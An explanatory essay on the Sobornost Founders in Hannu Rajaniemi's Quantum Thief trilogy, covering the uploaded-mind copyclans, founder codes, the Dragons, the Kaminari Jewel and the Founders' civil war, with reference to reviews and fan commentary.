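# Matjek Chen and the Sobornost Founders: Concentrated Power in Hannu Rajaniemi's Quantum Thief Trilogy

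## Who are the Sobornost Founders, and how did they come to rule?

The Sobornost Founders are the rulers of the inner Solar System in three science fiction novels by the Finnish writer Hannu Rajaniemi: *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). They all began as humans. They moved their minds into computers when that technology was new, made many copies of themselves, and over some centuries became something close to gods. Matjek Chen is the most powerful of them, and Joséphine Pellegrini is his chief rival.

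Rajaniemi tells much of the story through a thief, Jean le Flambeur, who takes after Arsène Lupin, the gentleman burglar of Maurice Leblanc's French crime stories. In the first chapter, released by the American publisher as *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (Reactor, 2011), Jean is in the Dilemma Prison, a Sobornost jail where inmates must repeatedly choose whether to shoot the prisoner in the next cell. Mieli, a warrior who serves Pellegrini, breaks him out because Pellegrini needs something stolen. Jean is not a Founder, but he knew the Founders centuries earlier, when they were ordinary people (Goldschlager, *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy*, 2012). Readers learn much of the Founders' history in fragments and out of order, through recovered memories and stories within stories, and fan accounts of it disagree in places.

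Two powers hold most of the trilogy's Solar System. According to Orion's Arm's *Book Review*, the Sobornost, a collective of uploaded minds, controls the inner planets, and the zoku control Saturn and the outer system. A few smaller societies survive between them, including the Oubliette, a city that walks across Mars on mechanical legs, and Sirr, the last human city on Earth.

The zoku, named after a Japanese word for a clan or tribe, descend from the guilds of online role-playing games. Each zoku is a society with a shared purpose, which its members treat as a game. Quantum entanglement, a correlation between particles, binds the members together, and they carry it in jewels. In an interview, Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi* (2014), Rajaniemi traced the idea to the no-cloning theorem, the result in physics that nobody can perfectly copy a quantum state. He had wondered what a thief could steal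 in a society with no scarcity, and entanglement was an answer.

For example, in the opening of the third novel, Rajaniemi's *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)* (2014), Jean secretly causes a conflict over flight paths, then settles it for the Highway-zoku, which manages interplanetary traffic. He receives a jolt of entanglement and the rank of Level 4 Navigator. Entanglement gives its holder a say in the zoku's collective will, but the jewels also force their holders to obey that will, and Jean's scheme depends on this. According to TV Tropes' *The Quantum Thief*, a fan wiki page, the elders with the most influence have almost no freedom left to act on their own. The zoku are therefore not simply the free side in the war, though the blogger SelfAwarePatterns (2015), in *A darker vision of the post-singularity*, finds them far more appealing than the Sobornost.

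### Uploads and gogols

An upload is a human mind copied into a computer, where it can run. Whoever controls the computer can copy the mind again, edit it or delete it. In the novels, such a mind is called a "gogol", an allusion to Nikolai Gogol's *Dead Souls*, in which a swindler buys dead serfs who still count as living on the tax rolls. A gogol is usually in a similar position, because the person has died but somebody still owns the mind and makes it work.

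People learned to upload minds before anyone could build a general artificial intelligence from scratch. When the Sobornost did try to make minds on a non-human pattern, the result was the Dragons, which have no consciousness and are almost impossible to contain. In the novel itself, Chen made them, though some fan lists credit another Founder. After that failure, according to TV Tropes contributors, the Sobornost ran all its systems on spliced and altered copies of human minds. In a battle scene that Goldschlager quotes from *The Fractal Prince*, even the mind in a tiny missile's warhead is one of the commander's "copybrothers".

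SelfAwarePatterns recalls an interview in which Rajaniemi described the dangerous AI as a plot device for keeping the story among human-like agents. Because AI is dangerous in the novels, all skilled labour comes from copied people, and power goes to whoever has the most copies.

### From the upload camps to the Collapse

The trade in minds began on Earth in the second half of the twenty-first century. Wealthy families could buy an upload as insurance, as Chen's parents did for him when he was four. Poor families experienced the trade differently, as *The Quantum Thief* describes through Xuexue, a resident of the Oubliette who spends her days smiling at a red robot in a garden.

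Xuexue used to be a recruiter who persuaded parents in distress, for instance after a natural disaster, to let her employers upload their children. At the Iridescent Gateway of Heaven, a camp in the Ordos desert in northern China, the staff put the children through harsh training and then uploaded them. The training presumably made the minds more useful to a buyer. Drones later raided the operation, and *The Fractal Prince* suggests that Chen may have sent them. Fearing for her life, Xuexue uploaded herself. She became a captive gogol on Mars and later a citizen.

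The Fedorovist movement opposed this trade. Gill's *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur* defines Fedorovism as a movement on Earth, before the Collapse, to liberate enslaved uploads. It was named after Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian philosopher who hoped that science would end death. At least one future Founder who fought in it had a personal grievance against the trade. Sumanguru is said to have escaped from an upload camp at eleven, become a Fedorovist leader in Central Africa and wiped out the gogol trade there single-handedly. If the drones over the Ordos desert were Chen's, he was attacking the trade too.

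During the Collapse that followed, Earth's economy failed, the zoku and the gogols fled the planet, and rogue nanotechnology called wildcode spread over the surface. Gill gives the cause as unknown, but had not yet read the third novel when the glossary went online. TV Tropes contributors report that in *The Causal Angel*, Jean and Pellegrini are revealed to have caused the Collapse, and that Jean left her in horror once he understood what he had done. If the wiki's account of the plot is right, Pellegrini, one of the Founders, helped wreck the world whose dead and dying the Sobornost promised to save.

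The Founders completed their rise largely by copying themselves. They filled the collective they had created with millions of their own copies, whose combined computing power they could draw on. Other people who joined became, in Gill's words, "slaves to the copyclans" (a copyclan is all the copies of one Founder). The Founders housed these populations in guberniyas, planet-sized computers named after the old Russian word for a province. They then fought the zoku in the Protocol War and won. Jupiter, until then a zoku home, was destroyed in an event called the Spike, and some of the refugees settled on Mars. The Founders did not conquer the whole solar system, and Gwern, in *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, finds one reason implied in the text, which is that the Sobornost is fully occupied with containing the Dragons it already has.

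By the time of the novels, then, the heirs of a movement against mind slavery run the largest slave economy in the Solar System, and they still go out to collect. On Mars, pirates in Sobornost service steal minds from living people without consent, and copies of the Founder Vasilev appear to direct them. On Earth, the Sobornost once tried to upload every mind on the planet, and wildcode defeated the attempt. The treaty that followed, the Cry of Wrath Accords, obliges it to buy gogols from licensed hunters who dig them out of the desert. Part of the plot of *The Fractal Prince* turns on a proposal to loosen the treaty so that Sobornost machines can do the harvesting themselves. When a councilwoman's murder threatens the deal, the officer whom the Sobornost is supposed to send is a copy of Sumanguru, the boy who escaped the camp. (The one who turns up is Jean in disguise.)

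No Founder seems to have announced a change of sides. The reversal was partly forced, since the Dragons had closed off the alternative to human minds. The rest of the explanation is that the Fedorovists opposed death as well as slavery, and a ruler who cares most about preventing death can defend uploading people without their consent because it at least saves them.

### The seven Founders

The Sobornost's ships carry the carved faces of seven Founders. According to TV Tropes, most of the seven were leading scientists of the 2060s and the story takes place thousands of years later. But Jean, who narrates, says that Chen's parents have been dead "for centuries".

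- Matjek Chen was a precocious child. In the third novel his four-year-old copy remembers crashing a quantum derivatives market on a visit to his mother's office. His copies specialise in physics, and the Great Common Task began with him.
- Joséphine Pellegrini takes her name from the Countess of Cagliostro, an adversary of Lupin's in Leblanc's stories. She was dying when she uploaded. In the novels she is the schemer and recruiter among the Founders, and was once Jean's employer and lover.
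- Sumanguru, the camp survivor and guerrilla leader, became the Sobornost's warmind, or military commander. He shares his name with a medieval West African king.
- Anton Vasilev was a virtual pop star with millions of worshippers. Pellegrini recruited him to be the Founders' public face and endorser, and his copies still look like a handsome blond boy of about fifteen.
- The hsien-kus are historians and sociologists who rebuild the past in simulations. The other Founders regard them as silly aunts, though their largest project would take the Earth apart molecule by molecule in order to record it.
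- The Engineer-of-Souls, whom Pellegrini calls Sasha, studied in Minsk. He grows new kinds of minds in a garden inside his guberniya, and he made the Archons, the wardens of the Dilemma Prison. His title echoes Stalin's phrase for writers, "engineers of human souls", and the interviewer in SciFiNow's *Hannu Rajaniemi* describes the whole Sobornost as Stalinist.
- Chitragupta is the most obscure of them, probably a mystic and mathematician. In Hindu tradition Chitragupta is the god who keeps the record of each person's deeds for judgement after death.

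Gill treats the Engineer and Chitragupta as one person, while other lists separate them. The seven faces suggest two people, since Gill's version gives only six names. This is not conclusive, because some accounts make the hsien-kus twins, who could account for two of the seven. But the Engineer has a nickname, a university and a trade that are not attributed to Chitragupta, so they are more likely to be separate Founders.

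### The Great Common Task

The Founders say they rule to carry out the Great Common Task, which is to upload and preserve every mind and so abolish death. The phrase comes from Fedorov, a nineteenth-century thinker whose *Philosophy of the Common Task* was published after his death. In Big Think's paraphrase, he regarded mortality as little more than a design flaw that science could help correct. Vidokle and Zhilyaev (2017), in *Art without Death*, describe the material resurrection of everyone who ever lived as the basis of Cosmism, the movement that formed around such ideas. The collective's name is also Russian. Young (2013), in *Russian Thought lecture 9*, explains sobornost' as part of an emphasis on unity and community, and contrasts this with the Western habit of starting from a single thinking mind and then having to prove that other people exist.

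Rajaniemi keeps Fedorov's universal scope and trust in technology but changes the method. Fedorov wanted to bring the dead back in material form, whereas the Sobornost despises matter and keeps people as data. The hsien-kus' simulated ancestors are the nearest thing in the novels to the resurrection Fedorov wanted. Rajaniemi also changes the community, whose commanding members are millions of copies of seven people.

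The Task also explains the war with the zoku. A mind stored as ordinary data can last as long as somebody keeps backing it up, but a quantum state cannot be backed up, so its loss is final. The Sobornost therefore rejects all quantum technology, with what Gwern calls "religious fervor", and its members call the zoku "quantum filth". The Founders can already upload minds, but to finish the Task they would have to change the laws of physics that make such losses possible. Two descriptions of their goal are therefore compatible. Worlds Without End's *The Fractal Prince* describes it as uploading all of humanity to conquer death, and Kirkus Reviews' *The Fractal Prince* as total control of reality.

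The Founders have not shared the benefits widely. Goldschlager infers that ordinary people still lack the Founders' immortality, because otherwise Chen would not need the Kaminari Jewel, a lost device that can rewrite physics and is central to the plot.

Rajaniemi told Gwern that he learned of Cosmism in the mid-2000s from blog posts, such as one by Nader Elhefnawy citing an essay by the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. He later learned more from John Gray's book *The Immortalization Commission*, which came out in 2011, too late to have shaped the first novel. He also remembered discussing Cosmism and *The Quantum Thief* with the novelist Charles Stross, whom he knew from an Edinburgh writers' group.

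Stross has argued that Western transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits, descends historically from Cosmism. Gwern rejects this because hardly any of Fedorov's work was available in the West at the time, his major book reached English readers only around 1990, and the early writers on cryonics and life extension show no sign of his influence. By Gwern's account, Rajaniemi does not endorse Stross's thesis either and treats Cosmism as a much later influence. Gwern thinks Cosmism suited the novels because it was unfamiliar, so readers see the Founders' creed as a morality of its own rather than as a version of the Western transhumanism they already know.

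## How does a Founder rule through millions of copies of one mind?

A Founder fills every important post with copies of himself or herself and makes other people's uploaded minds do the remaining work. In the opening chapter published by Reactor, Jean calls the Founders "god-kings with a trillion subjects". Each Founder governs from a guberniya, and the system works only if the copies obey and the Founder can recognise them.

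### From the Prime to the warhead

The Prime is the original and highest-ranking copy of the Founder. It branches by making a copy that starts with the same memories and then has a life of its own. The copies branch in turn, and together they form the copyclan. A member takes the Founder's name in lower case, so "a chen" is one of Matjek Chen's copies.

Goldschlager explains that the copies branched off at different times and hold more or fewer of the Founder's key memories, depending on the level of their tasks. According to Lewyland's *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy* (2015), a detailed blog commentary, a copy that is too many branchings away from the Prime also loses the Founder code, the defining memory that gives access to the Founder's powers. This presumably limits the damage when an enemy captures a low-ranking copy.

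Earlier generations of a Founder outrank later ones and command *xiao* from them and from all other gogols. The word is Chinese for the respect that children owe their parents, but in the novels it is engineered. Lewyland describes it as hard-coded respect and fear, and TV Tropes contributors describe it as religious awe that the Founders programmed into every mind in the collective, including their own later copies. A Founder needs a built-in rule of seniority because every copy remembers being the Founder, and without such a rule any of them could claim to be the rightful ruler.

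A space battle in *The Fractal Prince* shows the system working. A sumanguru commands a Sobornost fleet against the zoku near a cosmic string, an extremely thin and dense thread left over from the destruction of Jupiter. The string forms a loop ten kilometres long and is heavier than the Earth. It cuts a wedge, called the deficit angle, out of the space around it, so light from a single ship can reach an observer by two paths. The zoku see double, and the Sobornost ships attack from the string's shadow.

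To steer through this distorted region, the commander needs to see the battle from every position at once. He works in a battle vir, a simulated environment, and looks through the eyes of all his copies, "from the lowest nanomissile warhead mind to his own elevated branch", which is aboard an oblast ship. Like the guberniyas, the smaller vessels are named after Russian administrative districts. Gill describes the raions as tiny diamond shards that the copyclans use in battle.

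The sumanguru has copies of himself to report to him and to crew his missiles. A human admiral has to rely on officers who may be frightened, ambitious or mistaken, and would struggle to find a crew for a missile. Copies synchronise their memories whenever they are together, so when the mind in a warhead dies, the clan loses only what that mind has experienced since its last synchronisation.

A copyclan seems closer to a very obedient family than to a single mind, so Goldschlager's conclusion that the Founders have essentially become hiveminds is probably too strong. By Lewyland's account, even exact copies in the same situation stay synchronized for only seconds, because each sees and hears slightly different things, and branches of one Founder sometimes end up killing each other. The reviewer in Strange Horizons complained that the jargon in the battle chapter threatens to bury important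 plot information, which may be one reason readers describe the copyclans differently.

### Other people's gogols

Below the copyclans are the gogols of everyone else, the least powerful of whom Lewyland describes as literal components in machines.

Copying takes away a worker's bargaining power. When Mieli breaks Jean out of the Dilemma Prison, he says that he has reformed and can no longer steal. She replies that she will throw him out and go back for another one. Several million copies of him are still in the prison, and he changes his mind within moments. An owner can also reset a mind that has become difficult. In *The Causal Angel*, the four-year-old Matjek starts to suspect that he is dead. Jean could roll the boy's gogol back a few days so that he forgets the question, and he considers it but decides against it.

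Editing can also make the edited person grateful. After the prison break, Mieli feels a rough edge in her mind and wonders whether she came back the same. The pellegrini who travels in her head touches her cheek, and the discomfort is gone. Mieli almost cries with relief. The pellegrini tells her that one day she will stop "worrying about who is who" and realise that the copies "are all you".

Joséphine Pellegrini does not apply this teaching to herself. Lewyland points out that she was the last of the Founders' Primes to leave Earth, clinging to a body crippled by age, and that even her copies avoid death and interruption where they can. The Founders expect other people to treat their copies as interchangeable, which benefits whoever is using those copies up.

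According to TV Tropes, the Sobornost regards only the original of a person as an individual, so later copies have no standing. The hsien-kus go further in their simulations of Earth's past. Whenever they learn a new historical fact, they erase a simulated world and its people and run a corrected version. Jean remarks that "only those who really existed have the right to live." The hsien-kus do this for the Great Common Task, which is supposed to abolish death.

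### Which copy can a Founder trust?

Obedient copies are of little use to a Founder who cannot tell them from impostors. Gwern treats this as a practical security problem, separate from the philosophical question of what makes someone the same person. An enemy can copy a cryptographic key, steal a quantum key, extract a memorised password from the mind that holds it, or break into trusted hardware. Faces and voices are even easier to imitate.

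The first chapter of the trilogy contains two such deceptions. In the prison, Jean meets an inmate with his face, his sense of humour and one of his favourite books. The inmate is the All-Defector, a being that copies its opponents and always betrays them, and it shoots him. Later, as Jean returns to life, he remembers robbing "a mind made of diamond" by hiding inside it and lying until it mistook him for one of its own thoughts.

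Gwern interprets Rajaniemi's solution through two questions from the TV series *Babylon 5*, in which one ancient race asks people "Who are you?" and its opponents ask "What do you want?" In the trilogy, what people want determines who they are. A Founder can treat anyone who wants the same thing as the same person, and can trust them because that want never changes. A Founder code is a memory of whatever fixed that want.

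- Sumanguru's code holds blood, fire, electricity and screaming children. He wants enemies to destroy.
- Chen's code, as Gwern reads it, is the trauma of watching his father's assassination on a live stream. It left him determined to defeat death. Lewyland instead describes a child who learned what death is from recordings of strangers dying, and is unsure whether this memory is the code at all.
- Pellegrini's code is her last thought as she was dying and being uploaded, a desperate wish that her lover Jean would one day come back to her.

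In both accounts, Chen hates death because he watched other people die, and four-year-old Matjek, the copy of him as a child, does not have that memory. By the Founders' own test, the boy is not Matjek Chen, although Chen grew from him.

Rajaniemi has said that Gwern's review captures the emotional core of the trilogy, which gives its reading unusual support. The reading is less complete as an account of security, because a Founder code is still a memory that a thief can steal. In *The Fractal Prince*, Jean lures a sumanguru into a simulation whose lowest layer he controls, takes the code, and goes to Sirr disguised as Sumanguru. The disguise works even though Jean has the memory without the desire behind it, and according to TV Tropes contributors, he uses it again near the end of the third novel.

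Lewyland also argues that the hsien-kus should be able to reconstruct the other Founders' defining moments and read the codes off them, because they run detailed simulations of the Earth where the Founders grew up. The hsien-kus insist that their simulations do not go down to the quantum level, but Lewyland doubts that a usable copy of a mind would need that much detail. The novels do not seem to answer this. The codes are better at exposing a copy that has drifted from the Founder than at stopping a determined thief.

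### The price of staying the same person

Drift is a serious danger for a Founder, because a mind that is free to change will eventually differ from what it was. Inside a guberniya, minds can run so fast that they live through thousands of years in a few days of outside time. Gwern compares such a mind to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time until none of the originals is left.

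Gwern bases the central argument of the review on this. If other copies recognise a Founder by what the Founder wants, then a Founder whose desires change becomes unrecognisable, and loses both the powers behind the code and the trust of the clan. A Founder who wants to survive must therefore keep wanting the same things forever. Pellegrini cannot give up her search for Jean, and Chen cannot make peace with death, however many people his war against it kills.

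The Founders' rule lets them check whether a copy will pursue their goals, which is what they most need to know about it. The rule is not foolproof, because wants are no harder to edit than memories. A Founder could instead accept any copy that had developed from the original by gradual steps, each of which it agreed to at the time, just as friends still know a person who has changed a great deal over a lifetime. But that test relies on the copy's history, which is as easy to forge as a password where memories can be edited.

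Jean has the same problem, though he rules no empire. The password to his sealed memories is also a defining memory, of a poor boy in a desert jail who was certain that there is always a way out. In a 2010 interview that Gwern quotes, Rajaniemi described Arsène Lupin as a man who can break the law but remains a prisoner of the "rules of identity", because he always falls back into the character he invented. Rajaniemi wanted to know whether such a man could change at heart if he could rewrite his own mind. Jean does change, in the Dilemma Prison, where the Archons alter each prisoner's brain slightly after every death. The Founders' power depends on remaining themselves, so they have good reason to avoid such treatment.

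### The zoku and the ban on quantum technology

The zoku prove identity with jewels whose quantum states nobody can duplicate. A thief can take a jewel from its owner, but two people can never hold the same proof of identity at once. The zoku accept such thefts because the group survives them.

The zoku keep backups of their members. According to Lewyland, they restore a member only after a death, so there are never several copies of the same person at once. The restoration may be imperfect. In *The Quantum Thief*, the young detective Isidore feels that his zoku girlfriend, Pixil, is not quite the same after she dies and is restored.

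This way of life also restricts its members, because the jewels, in Gwern's words, "slowly brainwash you into an appendage of the zoku". A newcomer can refuse a request from the collective by giving up a little entanglement, but an elder has to want whatever strengthens the zoku, just as a Founder has to want whatever the Founder code preserves from one moment in the past.

The Sobornost's ban on quantum technology follows from the Great Common Task, but it also suits the way the Founders rule. If minds depended on quantum states, they could be moved from one machine to another but not copied, so a Founder could never have become a copyclan and no one could have mass-produced the gogols who do the work. The Founders don't seem to give this as a reason for the ban, but if the Sobornost adopted zoku technology throughout, it would have to give up its system of government.

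In return, the Sobornost gives up entanglement's ability to help separated players coordinate without communicating. In the CHSH game, a standard example, two players who cannot talk to each other win at most 75% of rounds by ordinary means, but about 85% if they share entangled particles. Entanglement still cannot carry messages faster than light, and Gwern defends Rajaniemi against readers who think he claims it can.

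The Founders police the ban among themselves. The hsien-kus assure a visitor they take for a sumanguru that their simulations stop short of the quantum level, so they have committed no heresy. Pellegrini is less scrupulous. Lewyland notes that she has no moral objection to zoku technology, and in the first novel a "quantum umbilical" connects Mieli to the body the pellegrini made for Jean.

### Dragons

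The Sobornost needs a trillion enslaved people because its attempt to improve on the human mind produced the Dragons instead of obedient machines. The Dragons lack self-awareness, which Gill calls a "self loop". They improve themselves and consume whatever complexity they find, including, in Lewyland's account, one another. The Sobornost keeps them in sealed virs.

Gwern argues that the trilogy's factions make do with human-like minds and ordinary software because superhuman intelligence is "too possible". The novelist Vernor Vinge made room for human characters by inventing physics that prevents superhuman minds in parts of his galaxy. Rajaniemi lets anyone build one, but an intelligence that optimises without limit gives up every human value for power and growth, so the faction that releases it can use it only as a weapon of last resort. Gwern compares these intelligences, called Dragons,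 to nuclear bombs and describes a fragile understanding among all the factions to build nothing that could turn into one.

Rajaniemi did not necessarily expect real AI to turn out this way, according to SelfAwarePatterns. Lewyland compares the trilogy's order of events to economist Robin Hanson's work on uploads arriving before AI.

Fear of Dragons may also explain why a Founder keeps millions of separate copies instead of growing into one gigantic mind. In *The Fractal Prince*, Pellegrini wishes she could share Jean's thoughts completely, then reflects that "that way lie Dragons". Lewyland speculates from this line that merging minds can create a Dragon.

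The danger does not explain all of the slavery. In the published opening of *The Causal Angel*, Jean searches the Solar System's public records with a swarm of agents "distantly descended from rats and nematode worms", so simple work of this kind evidently does not require a human being. The Sobornost uses human gogols even in its smallest devices, and at least some of that seems to be by choice.

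The Dragons are not wholly beyond control either. When Chen released them on Earth, he forbade them to touch only one place, Matjek's jannah, the computer that stored his childhood backup. Lewyland finds no clear answer to how anyone confines them again afterwards.

Chen also uses them in everyday government. His copies travel on Sobornost ships as observers, to keep quarrels between the Founders from harming the collective's larger goals. Lewyland gathers from a sumanguru's memories that each of these chens carries a caged Dragon. This strongly deters anyone from capturing one to extract Chen's code. It also means that a fleet commander who can trust all his own copies, down to the warheads, may still share his ship with another Founder's copy who could destroy them all.

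## Why do Chen, Pellegrini and the other Founders turn on one another?

The Founders agree on the Great Common Task, but they distrust one another, and the Kaminari Jewel gives them something worth fighting over. Whoever uses it can rewrite the laws of physics for everyone else, so no Founder can safely leave it to a rival.

The Founders have long distrusted one another. Chens have travelled with other Founders' fleets as observers since a conflict called the Dragon Wars, and TV Tropes contributors add that some Founders are said to be at war with themselves. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (37)* (2022) suggests that conflicts among the Founders lie behind even the first novel, which is mostly a heist story set on Mars.

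### Old grievances

Sumanguru has a grievance against Chen. In *The Fractal Prince*, Jean finds a sumanguru warmind trapped in a Schrödinger's Box, a zoku device with a simulated world inside it. Both seem to remember that Chen betrayed Sumanguru, and Jean offers the sumanguru revenge if he comes out. The sumanguru refuses because he also blames Jean for letting him be trapped. Jean then tricks him out of his Founder code.

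Vasilev quarrels with Pellegrini, who recruited him as the Founders' public face. In *The Causal Angel* she regrets how she recruited him and says she "left him with a wound that never healed". The Engineer-of-Souls, by contrast, had romantic feelings for her when they were both human.

By the end of *The Quantum Thief*, the other Founders are threatening Pellegrini, and it becomes clear that she freed Jean to use him against them. He suits the task because the Founders' defences depend on recognising one another, and he is very good at impersonating people.

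She also gets the Engineer to build a creature called the Hunter. According to Gill, she uses it to find Jean and Mieli after they leave Mars, which is puzzling because Mieli works for her. She may have needed to convince the other Founders that she had nothing to do with the escape. That would fit Lewyland's description of her as continually playing both sides.

### What the Kaminari Jewel does

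Gwern describes the prize as left over from a past Singularity, a burst of runaway technological change. That Singularity was presumably the Spike, which destroyed Jupiter some years before the story begins. Goldschlager reports that the Jewel can "disable Planck locks". Lewyland describes these locks as a kind of encryption on the smallest scale of physical reality, which stops anyone from computing with reality at that scale or altering it.

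Zinda, a zoku character in the third novel, argues that any universe with people in it must have such locks. Without them, someone could quickly solve NP-complete problems, whose answers are easy to check but apparently very hard to find. Lewyland equates this ability with predicting the future and rewriting the past. Chen would need to open the locks to finish the Great Common Task.

The Jewel is difficult to use because it tests its user. According to Gwern, nobody can fool it because it traces causality, and it rejects anyone whose ideals are unworthy. Gwern and Mundy Reimer's *Book Review - The Causal Angel* (2020) both connect the trilogy with "coherent extrapolated volition", AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. A test of this kind would have to look beyond a user's request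 to the user's character.

A person who failed the test could try to become better, but a Founder who comes to want different things loses the Founder code and the trust of the copyclan. Gwern concludes that a Founder therefore needs somebody else to use the Jewel for them. Chen and Pellegrini each look for such a person, and much of the plot follows from their choices.

### Chen looks for himself as a child

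Chen's candidate is the copy of him that his parents had made when he was four, before he saw the death that fixed his aims. The copy is still on Earth, in a jannah in a desert full of wildcode and jinn, bodiless minds looking for bodies to steal. The boy plays there on a simulated beach. According to TV Tropes, his memory resets every few minutes so that he will not notice he is alone.

Pellegrini sends Jean to steal the same copy, which Strange Horizons describes as the first ever made of the first Sobornost god. Kirkus Reviews (2012) describes the job as looting the mind of the oldest of the chens. The oldest chen also has the least experience, having lived only four years and a very long afternoon.

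Jean reaches the boy, and *The Causal Angel* opens with the two of them escaping from Earth in a tiny ship called the *Wardrobe*. The inside of the ship is a simulated bookshop, which Jean built from one of Matjek's dreams. Matjek has just finished *The Last Battle*, the last of C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, in which most of the main characters turn out to have died. He slams the book down and complains, "They can't just all die! It's not fair!" He wants to know if there is a different ending.

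Jean finds the boy's stare uncomfortable because the boy has the same intense blue gaze as the man who once caught Jean and took his brain apart "neuron by neuron". Matjek wants to help search for Mieli and says he is good at working, but Jean tells him to read quietly instead.

At the end of the chapter, which Worlds Without End's *The Causal Angel* reprints in full, Jean returns to find snow falling in the bookshop, a lamppost where the café table was, and a Turkish Delight wrapper on the floor. Matjek has rewritten a simulation Jean made, and Jean cannot work out how. Jean, the narrator, calls the boy "the future god-emperor of the Solar System". Jean tries to undo the changes with a Founder code, and then a snowball hits him from behind.

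The young Matjek already has Chen's talent and objects to death, but he has not yet decided that other people may be sacrificed to end it. The Jewel might accept him for that reason, but it is also a weakness in Chen's plan, because a child innocent enough to pass the test might not make the wish Chen wants. *The Causal Angel, a review* (Corsair, 2014) notes that Matjek is later horrified by what his older self has done and by the thought of becoming him, but leaves open whether he will.

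### Pellegrini makes a candidate of her own

Pellegrini's candidate is Mieli. Gwern compares her to a pure young knight worthy of the grail, whom Pellegrini made but gave free will. The free will presumably matters because the Jewel traces a wish back to its cause. If Mieli wished only for what Pellegrini had programmed her to want, the wish would really be Pellegrini's.

It is hard to say how free Mieli is. She grew up among the Oortians, who live in hollowed-out comets at the edge of the Solar System. But according to TV Tropes, Pellegrini built her from machinery and some organic parts, and gave her traits that would make her an excellent warrior, a tracker able to hunt Jean down, and a loyal servant.

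Mieli served Pellegrini for two decades in the hope of getting back Sydän, another Oortian, whom she had lost on Venus. Mieli had fallen in love with her while the two of them were building enormous ice sculptures in space. Sydän wanted to see the inner Solar System and live forever. The third novel implies that Pellegrini had created Sydän to recruit Mieli. Lewyland remarks that Sydän is the only character made for a purpose who carries it out flawlessly.

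Mieli gives up more as the story goes on. On Mars she lets Pellegrini copy her mind in exchange for help saving Jean and the city. Goldschlager observes that Mieli then worries she has made herself less valuable, and that she recovers her sense of honour only when an army of her copies dies in the last battle of *The Fractal Prince*.

Pellegrini treats Jean much the same way. She puts him in a body that Mieli can limit or switch off, and places locks on his mind. Lewyland suspects she may even have arranged for him to read the Leblanc stories on which he modelled himself. Early in the third novel, Jean reflects that Mieli has spent her life chasing a lost love for nothing, and that this is what happens to people Pellegrini touches.

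### Jean's earlier plan

Jean had a plan too. In the third novel he finds an earlier, more ruthless version of himself stored aboard his old ship, the *Leblanc*. That Jean wanted the Jewel for his own ends but was not the kind of person who could use it. He therefore arranged to have his memory wiped and be sent to the Dilemma Prison, where small random changes to the inmates' minds gradually favour those who cooperate. He expected a kinder Jean to come out and use the Jewel for him.

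The prison did produce a kinder Jean, through the suffering of millions of his copies. This Jean was appalled by the plan and turned against the man who had devised it.

In Goldschlager's reading of the second novel, Chen has the Jewel but cannot use it. But according to TV Tropes, the object everyone is fighting over is revealed to be a fake in the novel's last moments, and Jean had already stolen the real one. Both could be true if Chen had the real Jewel long enough to learn that it rejected him, and Jean swapped it afterwards. In that case, Chen destroyed the Earth while looking for someone to use a Jewel he no longer had.

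### The war from Earth to Saturn

Chen releases the Dragons on Earth at the end of *The Fractal Prince*. They consume the planet but, on his order, spare the jannah. He seems to have planned to clear away everything around the boy and then collect him. But the order also makes the jannah the only safe place on Earth, and Jean takes shelter there.

Jean escapes by setting off a 150-kiloton nuclear explosive under a 3,000-ton shell that holds the *Wardrobe*. He takes Matjek and the compressed minds of the people of Sirr, which he keeps as books at the back of the shop. Chen has lost the child and destroyed the planet whose minds the Great Common Task was supposed to save. Mieli's ship, Perhonen, shoots her into space to save her from a Hunter and is then destroyed. Agents of the Great Game Zoku, the zoku intelligence service, pick her up.

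The Sobornost is fighting itself, though to outsiders the loss of Earth looks like the start of a Sobornost campaign to absorb everybody, and refugees crowd the routes out of the inner system. Jean warns Isidore, who now rules the Oubliette, that there is a civil war and that "the usual courtesies do not apply anymore". He expects the pellegrinis, vasilevs, hsien-kus and chens all to be looking for Mieli, because she has a copy of a Founder in her head and any of them would take her mind apart to get at it.

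The zoku are no gentler. Isidore searches the Oubliette's shared memory for Jean and finds something that links the end of Earth with the Spike and the Collapse. While Isidore is sending it to him, Jean sees Phobos fall from the Martian sky, and the connection goes dead. According to TV Tropes, the Great Game Zoku destroyed Mars, and the timing suggests that they wanted to keep Isidore's discovery secret. In the Oubliette's last moments, Isidore unlocks everyone's private memories so that nobody has to die as a stranger.

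Pellegrini's worst mistake is unleashing the All-Defector, the inmate that shot Jean in the Dilemma Prison and was hidden inside him through the first two novels. According to Lewyland, she does this to unite the Founders, presumably against a common enemy. It enslaves her instead. TV Tropes lists her under "Too Dumb to Live" because the name should have warned her. But she had always controlled people by finding out what they wanted and offering it to them, and the All-Defector wants only its own survival.

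The All-Defector also wants the Jewel, and its reason comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The All-Defector applies this to whole universes. Somebody in another universe might rewrite its laws so that it expands as fast as possible and erases its neighbours without warning. The All-Defector concludes that the only safe move is to do it first. On this reasoning, our universe still exists only because nobody else has managed it yet. Gwern points out that Rajaniemi spends only two paragraphs on this idea.

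Reviewers disagree about whether this improves the story. Reactor's *Endgame* (2014) praises the last book for taking its villain from the opening chapters of the first. Reimer would have preferred the Great Common Task to remain the main subject and wanted more of the adult Chen. The change leaves the quarrel between Chen and Pellegrini unsettled, because the All-Defector overtakes both before either can win.

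The fighting then reaches Saturn, where the zoku are holding Mieli in Supra City. Jean threatens to steal one of Saturn's rings and crashes the zoku's quantum communication network to distract them so he can free her. Moments later, a Sobornost fleet controlled by the All-Defector attacks, and the zoku can hardly coordinate a defence.

Jean finally confronts the All-Defector inside Chen's guberniya, which gives it almost unlimited computing power. The All-Defector defeats people by simulating them well enough to predict what they will do. Jean gets it to run more and more simulations of him, which become so accurate that they can do what he does, and some of them escape into the environment where the All-Defector is running. Lewyland connects this with what he takes to be the trilogy's main claim, that nobody can fully predict a person without making a perfect copy of them. According to TV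 Tropes, Jean sacrifices himself to save the young Matjek before the guberniya is wiped, and the adult Chen is defeated along with the All-Defector.

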